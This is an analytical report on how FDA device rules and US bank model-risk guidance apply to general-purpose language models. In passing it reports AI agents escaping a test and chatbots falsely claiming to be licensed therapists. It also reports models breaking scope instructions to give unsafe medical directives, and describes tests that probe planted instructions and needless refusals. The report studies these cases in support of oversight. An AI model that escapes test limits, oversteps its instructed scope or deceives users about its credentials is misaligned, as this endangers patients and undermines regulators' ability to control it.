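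New sector rules would leave oversight with regulators who know the field. *The Agentic Regulator* makes a proposal of this kind with four layers, some of which would require regulators to build systems they don't have. New sector rules are similar to the extensions that industry groups favour. Much of the difference is whether firms have to comply, and neither approach would have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping a test.

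These remedies are compatible, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, the Hugging Face incident is a reason to regulate developers, but it provides very little evidence about whether a bank can validate a chatbot.

### The reply that regulators approve uses

Supporters of the existing frameworks can reply that regulators approve products and uses, not models. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, authorises a device for a stated use, whatever is inside it. Khlaaf's comparison with aviation supports this reply, because nobody certifies or needs to certify a generic aircraft. When a bank uses a model to sort complaints into five folders, validators only have to assess the sorting.

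Critics can accept this for the complaint sorter. Ordinary software around the model can reject anything except the five permitted answers, so the limit holds whatever the model produces. But suppose the bank also launches a chatbot and instructs the model to discuss only mortgages. Customers can type anything, and the limit depends on the model following its instructions. Supporters would say the bank can test the chatbot, monitor it and withdraw it if it misbehaves. Critics would say the bank has stated a purpose without confining the model to it.

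The two sides therefore disagree about whether a firm can turn a general-purpose model into a product with fixed limits, and show that those limits hold, when they depend on the model's own behaviour. They also disagree about how much product approval can achieve when harm comes from a developer's tests or a customer's own agent.

In practice, the dispute comes down to seven questions:

1. Can a product that runs on a general-purpose model have a defined purpose, as medical device rules require, if its users can ask it about anything?
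2. Can a bank validate open-ended text when there is no single right answer to compare it with?
3. Can a manufacturer show before approval that a system is safe, as aviation expects, when the system's behaviour comes from training and not from a written design?
4. Can a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, make up for tests that sample only a small part of what a model might do?
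5. How long does an approval remain valid if the developer updates the model or users discover new abilities in it?
6. Can cybersecurity controls contain an agent that chooses its own steps and may obey instructions planted by an attacker?
7. Can a bank, hospital or airline take responsibility for a model that another company built, and who is responsible when no regulated firm is involved?

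## Medical devices: can a general-purpose model have a defined purpose?

In US medical device law, a product's purpose determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, how strictly, and what its manufacturer has to prove. The FDA has authority over software only if the software meets the legal definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can examine a bank whatever software it uses. The critics' claim that a general-purpose model has no stated purpose is therefore more serious for medical devices than for banking, because a product without a medical purpose can fall outside the framework.

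### From intended use to evidence

The first step is to decide whether a product is a device. By statute, it usually is if the company intends it to be used to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing by FDA staff for the agency's outside advisers, defines this "intended use" as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, as well as from what the company says. Suppose a firm sells an "image viewer" only to radiologists, with a button marked "find fractures". The FDA could probably still regulate it as a device even if the terms of use said it wasn't for diagnosis.

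Next, the FDA puts the device in one of three risk classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). It generally exempts the lowest-risk devices from review before sale. The others take one of three routes:

- A 510(k), or premarket notification, is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have a "predicate", meaning a comparable device already legally on the market. The manufacturer has to show that the two are substantially equivalent. They need the same intended use, and any technical differences mustn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
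- A De Novo request is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predicate.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices.

The FDA then judges the evidence against the intended use. For a narrow model that flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans for a radiologist, the intended use specifies the condition, the type of scan and the user, so the manufacturer knows what to test. The manufacturer collects scans with known diagnoses, then counts how many bleeds the software catches and how many healthy scans it wrongly flags. The tests don't need to show whether the software could find a broken wrist, because that is outside its intended use. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive.

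### Software that the FDA leaves alone

Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device, including software for hospital administration and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Software that supports clinicians' decisions is also exempt if it meets four criteria, which concern the data it takes in, its output, the kind of recommendation it makes, and whether the clinician can check the reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the last criterion, which requires that clinicians be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption is for professionals' tools, so software that gives patients specific advice about their own treatment is still a device that the FDA oversees.

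A language model fits the fourth criterion badly. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* advises companies that the more of a "black box" their software is to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device. A language model looks transparent because it can always give reasons for its recommendation. But it may not have reached the recommendation for those reasons, so a doctor who checks them may not be checking its actual basis.

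On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on both decision support and wellness products. The commissioner at the time, Martin Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that it was unusual for the agency to make substantial changes without asking for public comment. The decision-support guidance replaced a 2022 version that critics thought added conditions to those in the statute. New guidance can't repeal the four decision-support criteria, because they are statutory. National Law Review reports that under the new wellness policy, the FDA won't focus on products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria.

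Some products are legally devices but pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for them. This middle category includes some apps that send reminders to patients with chronic diseases.

All of these exemptions depend on a product staying in its category. In 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative feature that analyses users' data and makes personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature didn't need FDA review. That is plausible for a feature that comments on sleep and meals. If a similar feature also let users ask anything, one question about an insulin dose could take it out of the wellness category.

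### How open-ended output blurs a purpose

In their 2024 briefing, FDA staff described an app that tells users whether the medical literature records an interaction between a herb and a drug they enter. The FDA generally leaves such apps alone. But without enough control, a generative model running the same app might recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice, or invent an interaction. Their other example is a tool that summarises a patient's conversation with a doctor. If the model adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it performs a function that only a medical device is supposed to perform.

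Ordinary software usually malfunctions by doing its intended task badly, but the models in these examples malfunction by doing a different task, possibly one in a higher risk class. The staff concluded that uncertainty about a model's output makes it hard to confirm the limits of its intended use, and that the FDA may therefore struggle to choose a risk class.

The 510(k) route also becomes harder. The staff thought that even if a generative product had the same intended use as an older device, the FDA would probably find that its technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it did, the older device couldn't serve as the predicate.

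The FDA put these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. Craven (2024) reports in *Generative AI* that Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division that studies software reliability, listed open-ended inputs and outputs among the reasons intended use is hard to define. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), the committee wanted manufacturers to describe specific use cases, the care setting, the role of any human involved, and the guardrails on the model's inputs and outputs. These descriptions would be useful, but a description of a guardrail is much weaker evidence that it works than a test in which people try to get past it.

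The committee disagreed about how to handle off-label use, which means using a model for a purpose the FDA hasn't reviewed. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo said that AI models "can do a lot more than they're being tested to ...", and suggested that the committee consider either banning off-label use or monitoring it closely. Thomas Maddox of Washington University objected that the FDA approves a drug or device for one use and then lets clinicians decide how to use it. He called dictating use a "fool's errand" and doubted that the law allowed it.

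Maddox's argument is convincing for tools that doctors use. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label has usually chosen to do so and is responsible for that choice. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that talks to patients. If a conversation about insulin drifts to chest pain, no clinician has decided that the chatbot should handle chest pain, and the patient may not realise that anything has changed.

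The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. The FDA reported in its briefing, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), that it had authorised no AI-enabled device for mental health. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of mental health apps were on sale, most of them as wellness products without FDA review. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. Such claims make intended use even harder to determine, because a company may disclaim any medical purpose in its terms of use while its product tells a depressed teenager that it is a licensed professional. It isn't obvious which statement a regulator should treat as the company's intent.

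### Telling a model to stay within its purpose

The easiest way to give a general-purpose model a purpose is to write one into its instructions. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether this works with 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA hadn't authorised it, and that it had to follow two rules to remain a non-device. It could only give information that supported a health professional, and it couldn't replace or direct that professional's judgement. They specifically warned each model against giving directives in time-critical emergencies.

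Each model then received three requests. The first was about preventive care for a hypothetical patient. The second described one of five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each model gave 25 replies to each request. They then repeated the tests with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the instructions. The table shows how often the models gave device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment.

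| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final reply) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instructions worked for routine questions, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. They failed in emergencies. Adding 48 examples didn't reliably help, and Llama-3 gave the intern forbidden answers about twice as often with the examples as without them.

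These numbers overstate the danger in one way, because many of the device-like replies told the user to call emergency services or give naloxone (a drug that reverses an opioid overdose), as a bystander should. A model that followed its rules perfectly might have withheld this advice and let someone die. Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice clinically appropriate. That seems too generous, because their examples include Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

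The experiment is good evidence that written instructions alone couldn't keep these two models to a defined purpose. The researchers didn't test output filters, special training or a fixed list of permitted answers, any of which might work. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Weissman and colleagues attribute the failure to the method of control rather than to language models as such.

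They suggest two ways forward. One is to develop better methods of holding a model to an approved use. The other would drop the need for a defined purpose, either by authorising "generalized" decision support or by vetting the company instead of each product. The researchers concede that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety of a system with such a broad remit.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

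On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The paper is therefore evidence of how FDA staff are thinking, and companies don't have to follow it. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's earlier discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later.

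The FDA's first idea is a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, ranging from giving neutral information, such as a heart-risk score, to giving information that pushes the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid. Telling someone how to adjust their long-acting insulin is high, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

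A company's wording alone does not determine where an output falls on the grid. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct action without using words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA also wants to judge conversations by where they realistically lead, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions.

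The FDA doesn't use the grid to work out what a chatbot is really for, although it would be a sensible way to do so. As Covington points out, the grid applies to products that are already devices and doesn't help a developer decide whether its product is one. The FDA also doesn't explain how positions on the grid correspond to Classes I, II and III.

For evidence before approval, the FDA borrows from the way doctors qualify. Nobody tests a medical student on every patient they might ever meet. Medical schools and licensing boards test a range of abilities and then watch the student at work. The FDA would likewise test the finished device, as patients or clinicians will use it, rather than the model inside it. The first stage, which it calls benchmarking, has ten elements:

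| Group | Ability | What testers would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Slow escalation, false reassurance, sending too many or too few people to emergency care |
| Safety | Staying in scope | Straying under trick questions, planted instructions, emotional pressure or long conversations; refusing legitimate requests |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
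| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Plain language, empathy, undue pressure, users' excessive trust |
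| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rewordings, changes in the order of information |
| Generalisability | Fairness across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agents only | Safe action | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors, asking a human before irreversible steps |

The scope element matters most for purpose because it treats a product's purpose as measurable behaviour instead of a sentence on a label. Testers would try to talk an insulin assistant into discussing antidepressants. They would also check that it still answered reasonable questions about insulin, so a device that refused everything would fail.

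Scope and safety can conflict, however. Chest pain is outside the purpose of an insulin assistant, but the assistant mustn't ignore a patient who mentions it. It should probably tell the patient to get emergency help and stop there. Weissman and colleagues' results suggest that models have difficulty keeping to this limit, and testers will also have to decide exactly where it is. Testing whether a device stays in scope requires somebody to have defined the scope first. Lenz (2026) makes a related criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Manufacturers derive their pass marks from a written specification of what the device should do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question should arguably have come first.

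The second stage, clinical confirmation, has five possible forms, in rising order of rigour:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on past patients' data.
2. It runs the device alongside real care, with the outputs hidden from clinicians and patients (a "shadow deployment").
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases.
5. The manufacturer runs a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

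Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but many devices could avoid a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician.

This second stage is essential because the comparison with medical education is imperfect. Language models already score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) warns that this doesn't necessarily make them accurate in real settings. A new doctor with a perfect score has also spent years dealing with people, which teaches much that the exam doesn't test.

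The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it.

### The same insulin question, asked twice

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, and it shows what a narrow purpose can look like in practice. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025, under the number K253281, as a Class II prescription device. The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin-dose calculator. (Legally, both belong to a category called "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which gives an idea of how far the FDA can stretch an old category.)

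A clinician enters a treatment plan into UpDoc, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for changing the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. One part of the software handles the conversation, and UpDoc calculates the dose solely from the clinician's plan.

Suppose a doctor starts a patient on 14 units of insulin a day. The plan adds 2 units when the average of three morning readings is above 130, up to a maximum of 40 units. The patient reports 115, 128 and 127, which average about 123, so the dose stays at 14. If the app mishears "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes 135 and the dose rises to 16. That error could hurt someone, but the plan limits how much it can change the dose, and testers can measure how often it happens by reading known numbers aloud to the app.

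The patient then mentions blurred vision, which isn't in the plan. UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention rather than trying to interpret symptoms.

Suppose the patient gives a general chatbot the same readings and asks how much insulin to take tonight. The chatbot may ask sensible questions and also arrive at 14 units. But no doctor has set its target or maximum dose, and slightly different wording might produce 16 units or a refusal. If the patient mentions blurred vision, the chatbot may well offer an explanation and adjust its advice. To test the chatbot as thoroughly as UpDoc, someone would need to know the right answer for every kind of patient and for whatever they might say next.

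UpDoc needed FDA clearance to answer this question, but commercial chatbots currently don't. Companies have generally avoided having chatbots regulated as medical devices by stating that they aren't for medical advice. The chatbots' answers now seldom include this disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of language models' outputs with medical disclaimers fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

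Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is already an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms. Their case looks strong if intent includes design and distribution, since OpenAI built and named the product for health. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, whose developer can truthfully say it was designed for general use. The law therefore gives developers some reason to keep a product's purpose vague. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

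UpDoc's clearance is weaker evidence about language models than it might seem. The FDA's published letter and decision summary don't mention one. Other sources, including Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, describe a language model that talks to patients while a locked algorithm sets the dose. UpDoc says its app is the first FDA-cleared software with language models that talk to patients, yet the health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA hasn't authorised any generative AI-enabled device. Both statements could be true. In 2024, FDA staff used "generative AI-enabled device" only for devices in which generative AI is "integral" to the output or functionality, and the agency may think UpDoc's real function is calculating doses.

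The evidence the FDA reviewed also fits a dose calculator. In its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the agency lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on usability studies and software documentation. It also approved a plan for future changes, on condition that the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. An earlier Stanford trial did study a voice assistant for insulin, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes it as UpDoc's clinical origin. The public documents support the conclusion that a company can keep the dosing decision separate from the conversational part of a device, but they don't show how, or how well, UpDoc stops the conversational part from adding advice of its own.

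### Device rules in the EU and the UK

European device law also starts from a product's "intended purpose", which the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines as the use that the manufacturer gives in the labelling, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. This definition depends more on the manufacturer's own words than the American one does, so a developer that consistently disclaims medical use may find it easier to stay outside the EU's device rules. The UK's rules are based on older EU directives and also start from the manufacturer's stated purpose.

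*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* concludes that device rules apply to language models meant to influence clinical decisions, and that existing models probably don't meet them. The EU and the UK both require manufacturers to demonstrate safety and performance and to control later changes. Developers of general-purpose models say that nobody should use them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly does, so Europe has much the same gap as the United States.

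Stating a purpose doesn't remove every difficulty either. EU rules require manufacturers to define, estimate, reduce and monitor their devices' risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this process conflicts with the general abilities a model retains after a developer adapts it to one medical task. This extends Khlaaf's argument about hazard analysis to products that do have a stated purpose.

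### Whether design can impose a purpose

The company can design the herb-and-drug app to have a defined purpose, as with the bank's complaint sorter. The model would work out which herb and drug the user meant, and ordinary software would display the matching entry from a checked database. The model might pick the wrong entry, but it couldn't invent an interaction or recommend a treatment. But the company would give up much of what made the model attractive, since patients could only get answers that somebody wrote in advance.

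Restricting the input can also give a model a defined purpose. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which it reserves for promising new devices, to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. If such a tool accepts only X-rays, users cannot ask it unrelated questions, such as ones about insulin. Its reports are still free text and may contain serious mistakes, but the task is known and radiologists can check the results.

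The difficult case is a patient chatbot that, like the bank's mortgage chatbot, composes its own answers. Weissman and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on instructions alone, but their experiment doesn't settle whether combining training, filters and monitoring would be enough. The critics are right that no one has yet shown that it would. The FDA has reportedly authorised no generative devices, and UpDoc's safety comes from keeping the model out of dosing decisions.

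Independent tests of finished products could change this. The testers would need to hold long conversations, reword requests that the device had refused, and report how often it strayed from its defined purpose and how often it refused legitimate questions. Some of the FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation suit such tests better than others. A shadow deployment hides the device's replies from the patient, so the patient can't respond to them and the test can't show whether the conversation would drift. Tests with actors and prospective studies don't have this problem.

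A randomised trial could show whether patients benefit. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a trial that gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to get help from a language model or from another source. A similar trial could compare an insulin chatbot with a fixed protocol like UpDoc's, and record any advice the chatbot gives outside its purpose. The FDA's TEMPO pilot could also produce the missing evidence by letting companies collect data from real use, although patients will be using products that the FDA hasn't yet authorised. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

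The critics would have a stronger case if independent testers kept finding new ways past a device's limits after each fix. But if the device rarely exceeds those limits with real patients, and does little harm when it does, that would support the view that a purpose can depend on a model's behaviour.

Regulators would still have to decide how often a chatbot may stray from its purpose. A chatbot that holds 100,000 conversations a month and strays once in every 10,000 will do so about ten times a month, and even a few thousand flawless test conversations couldn't rule out that rate. The acceptable rate would also depend on the potential harm, since suggesting a recipe matters little, but telling a patient to double a blood thinner is unacceptable even once.

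## Banking: can open-ended output be validated?

A US bank can usually start using a new model without asking a regulator first. The bank itself has to check the model, and government examiners later review how well it did so. From 2011 to 2026, the method came from *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, better known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote it jointly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC.

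The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 but kept the core of its method. Validators examine how a model works, then compare its output with actual outcomes. This method suits a credit scorecard well, but it doesn't suit an assistant that writes to customers, because it's often unclear what the assistant's output should be compared with.

### Inventory and effective challenge

Under SR 11-7, a model was a quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be qualitative, such as an expert's opinion, but the output had to be quantitative. "This applicant has a 4% chance of defaulting within two years" is such an estimate, but "We're sorry about the fee and have refunded it" doesn't look like one, even though a language model writes it by calculating which words are likely to come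 next. The Consumer Bankers Association therefore had good reason to question whether generated text counted. The requirement for quantitative output also mattered in practice, because the error in a number can be measured and most of the validation method consists of measuring it.

A bank lists its models in an inventory, with enough information to understand each one's risks, and then decides which deserve the most attention. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it. A scorecard that decides $4 billion of car loans needs a thorough review, while a model that forecasts the branches' paper use needs very little.

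People who can disagree with the developers then examine the important models, a process regulators call "effective challenge". They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the product on time is not independent enough, however skilled they are.

### A scorecard through the three parts of validation

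The three parts of validation are conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. A bank might, for example, build a scorecard for car loans from the records of people who borrowed in 2021 and 2022.

To check conceptual soundness, validators review the list of characteristics and the weight on each, and ask whether the design makes sense. One characteristic is how often the applicant has moved house, because frequent movers in the sample defaulted more. A validator notices that the bank also lends to many soldiers, who move on army orders and usually repay. The developers confirm this and drop the characteristic.

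For outcomes analysis, validators compare the scorecard's predictions with what actually happened. The developers never used the loans from 2023, so validators can score those borrowers as if they were new applicants and count the defaults in each score band.

After launch, the bank carries out ongoing monitoring. Defaults take months or years to appear, so it also watches for earlier signs of trouble. If the bank starts selling loans through a phone app and the share of applicants under 25 rises from 8% to 25%, the scorecard is being used on people unlike those in its sample. The bank can tighten its limits or rebuild the scorecard before the losses occur.

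### A complaints assistant through the same three parts

The same bank now wants an assistant built on a general-purpose model to answer written complaints. A customer writes that the bank charged her a $35 overdraft fee on the day her pay arrived. Near the end of a long message, she adds that she doesn't recognise a $60 payment to an online shop. A good reply explains or refunds the fee. It also treats the $60 payment as possible fraud, because US law gives a bank a deadline for investigating payment errors that customers report.

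In SR 26-2, the regulators recommend starting development with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data and tests. The purpose in the inventory entry, "Answers complaints", is clear, but it rules out very few tests because people complain about everything a bank does, from mortgage rates to how staff treated a widow closing her husband's account.

Conceptual soundness changes more. The model has no list of characteristics for a validator to read, and its weights don't correspond to reasons that anyone can accept or reject. The regulators allow for this to some extent, writing that interpretability measures or "benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. The bank could give the same complaints to two language models and study the replies that differ. This would catch some errors, but both models were trained on similar text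 and may well miss the same $60.

Validators can still examine and effectively challenge everything the bank built around the model, such as its instructions, the fee schedule it consults and the rule that sends suspected fraud to a specialist. But while a scorecard's developers can delete one bad characteristic and predict the effect on every applicant, rewording an instruction might fix the replies about overdrafts and spoil some about mortgages. The bank would have to rerun all its tests to find out. Most banks also rent these models from a supplier, so they can inspect even less.

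Outcomes analysis is the hardest part of validation to apply to open-ended output. A bank can check a credit model's predictions against whether loans were repaid, but no later event shows whether a reply to a complaint was right. The bank could track resolved complaints or customer ratings instead, but both can mislead. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that a fee was correct, she may believe it and never write again, and the bank will record the complaint as resolved. Customers may also give high ratings to wrong answers that are polite and confident.

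The bank therefore needs people to mark the replies. SR 26-2 recommends outcomes analysis as a check on expert judgement when a model's design relies on that judgement, but for the assistant, expert judgement has to take the place of the outcome. If two experienced complaint handlers agree about only 90 of every 100 replies, a score of 97% on one handler's marking isn't obviously better than 94% on the other's.

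A bank can still check some of the text against facts. "We charged $35 on 3 March because your account was $12 short, and we'll refund it by Friday" contains an amount, a date, a reason and a promise, and ordinary software can compare each with the bank's records. Omissions are harder to catch, because every sentence in that reply could be true even if the assistant ignored a report of fraud.

The bank can deal with the omission by adding a separate model that flags complaints in which the customer may be reporting a payment they didn't make. Its output is yes or no, so validators can test it on thousands of old complaints that staff have already labelled. The 2011 method therefore works on this narrow part of the open-ended task. The bank can add similar models for reports of discrimination, bereavement and financial hardship, but not for problems that nobody has anticipated.

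Ongoing monitoring still works, but less well. The bank can easily see that complaints are getting longer or that more of them are in Spanish, but it's harder to see whether replies are getting worse because someone has to grade them. If the bank gets 5,000 complaints a day and the assistant makes a serious error in 1 in 1,000, five customers a day get a seriously wrong reply. Staff who check a random 100 replies a day will find, on average, one such error about every ten days, by which time some 50 customers will have been affected. Checking the replies most likely to be wrong, such as refusals and short answers to long complaints, should find errors faster.

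### How much a clean test proves

Before launch, the bank can run many test conversations and grade the replies. Even if the assistant passes all *n* independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still roughly 3/*n*. An assistant that fails in a share *p* of conversations has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

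After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, or up to 1,000 failures in a million conversations. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the bank would need 300,000 tests without a failure. One failure among the original 3,000 would raise it to nearly 1,600 in a million.

The formula also depends on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The tests have to be independent. A bank might write 100 complaints and have software reword each of them 30 times. If the assistant treats all 30 versions alike, the bank has really run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.
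- The tests have to resemble real use. If 2% of real complaints are in Vietnamese and none of the tests are, the assistant could mishandle every Vietnamese complaint (20,000 in a million) and still get a perfect result.
- The markers have to notice failures. If they miss one in five, the bound after 3,000 apparently clean tests rises from 1,000 to 1,250 in a million.

A bank needs both random tests and tests designed to trick the assistant. Tests designed to trick it find failures much faster, but they can't show how often it will fail with ordinary customers.

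The bound applies to narrow models too, but it rarely matters for a scorecard, because a lender expects to be wrong about many individual borrowers and only needs the default rate in each band to be about right. It also doesn't matter much for clumsy wording in a reply to a complaint, but it does matter for errors that are serious even when rare, such as ignoring a report of fraud.

Testing each complaint only once can also hide errors that depend on how the complaint is worded. Suppose the assistant replies correctly to 97 of 100 test complaints. The bank then sends each complaint ten more times, in different words, and only 85 get a correct reply every time. The first result made the assistant look more reliable than it is, because 12 of the 97 complaints got a wrong reply in at least one other wording.

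The bank can use the reworded complaints to find which kinds of complaint the assistant handles inconsistently, but the rewordings don't count as extra independent tests, so they don't lower the bound.

### What the regulators did in April 2026

SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13, narrowed the definition of a model. A model now has to be a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also removed generative and agentic AI from its scope, calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving".

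Narrow AI models stay in scope, but with lighter guidance. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the timing depends on the model and its use. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, including an appendix on safety and compliance. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, describes the change as the first reset of the supervisory posture since 2011.

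Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring SR 26-2, but the Federal Reserve notes that they may still act on violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model risk management. For generative and agentic AI, it says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

The exclusion is based on the technology, which gives odd results. The complaint sorter with five folders is out of scope because it runs on a generative model, even though validators could test it as easily as a scorecard. A language model that estimates an applicant's income from her bank statements is also out of scope, even though the bank could check the estimate against her payslips. An exclusion based on whether the output can be checked would have kept both tools in scope and left out only the assistant's free text.

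The agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects evidence from banks and the public and creates no duties. In July, CRA still described the request as planned.

### Examiners' questions and the state playbook

The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that examiners were already raising AI in routine examinations, both verbally and in writing. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) adds that US regulators had asked which limits banks place on advanced models and how they monitor them. Examiners can ask similar questions about the complaints assistant even though no model guidance applies to it. The evidence they request depends heavily on the examiner, since one may ask to see the marked test replies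 while another may accept a policy document.

State supervisors were the first to publish something more systematic. On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its AI Supervisory Framework, the playbook of questions, document requests and risk tiers mentioned earlier. Its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the framework as a resource for assessing AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that it covers the generative systems that the federal model guidance does not. For seven weeks, examiners at small state banks therefore had more published help with chatbots than examiners at the largest national banks.

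### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC published its own framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. The title is misleading for readers who follow AI research, where superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The OCC took the term from Executive Order 14434, which the Federal Register published on 2 October. The term covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The OCC also refers to "non-generative and non-agentic SI models", so the term includes small neural networks that detect stolen cards.

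The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six "pillars". Some components belong to more than one pillar.

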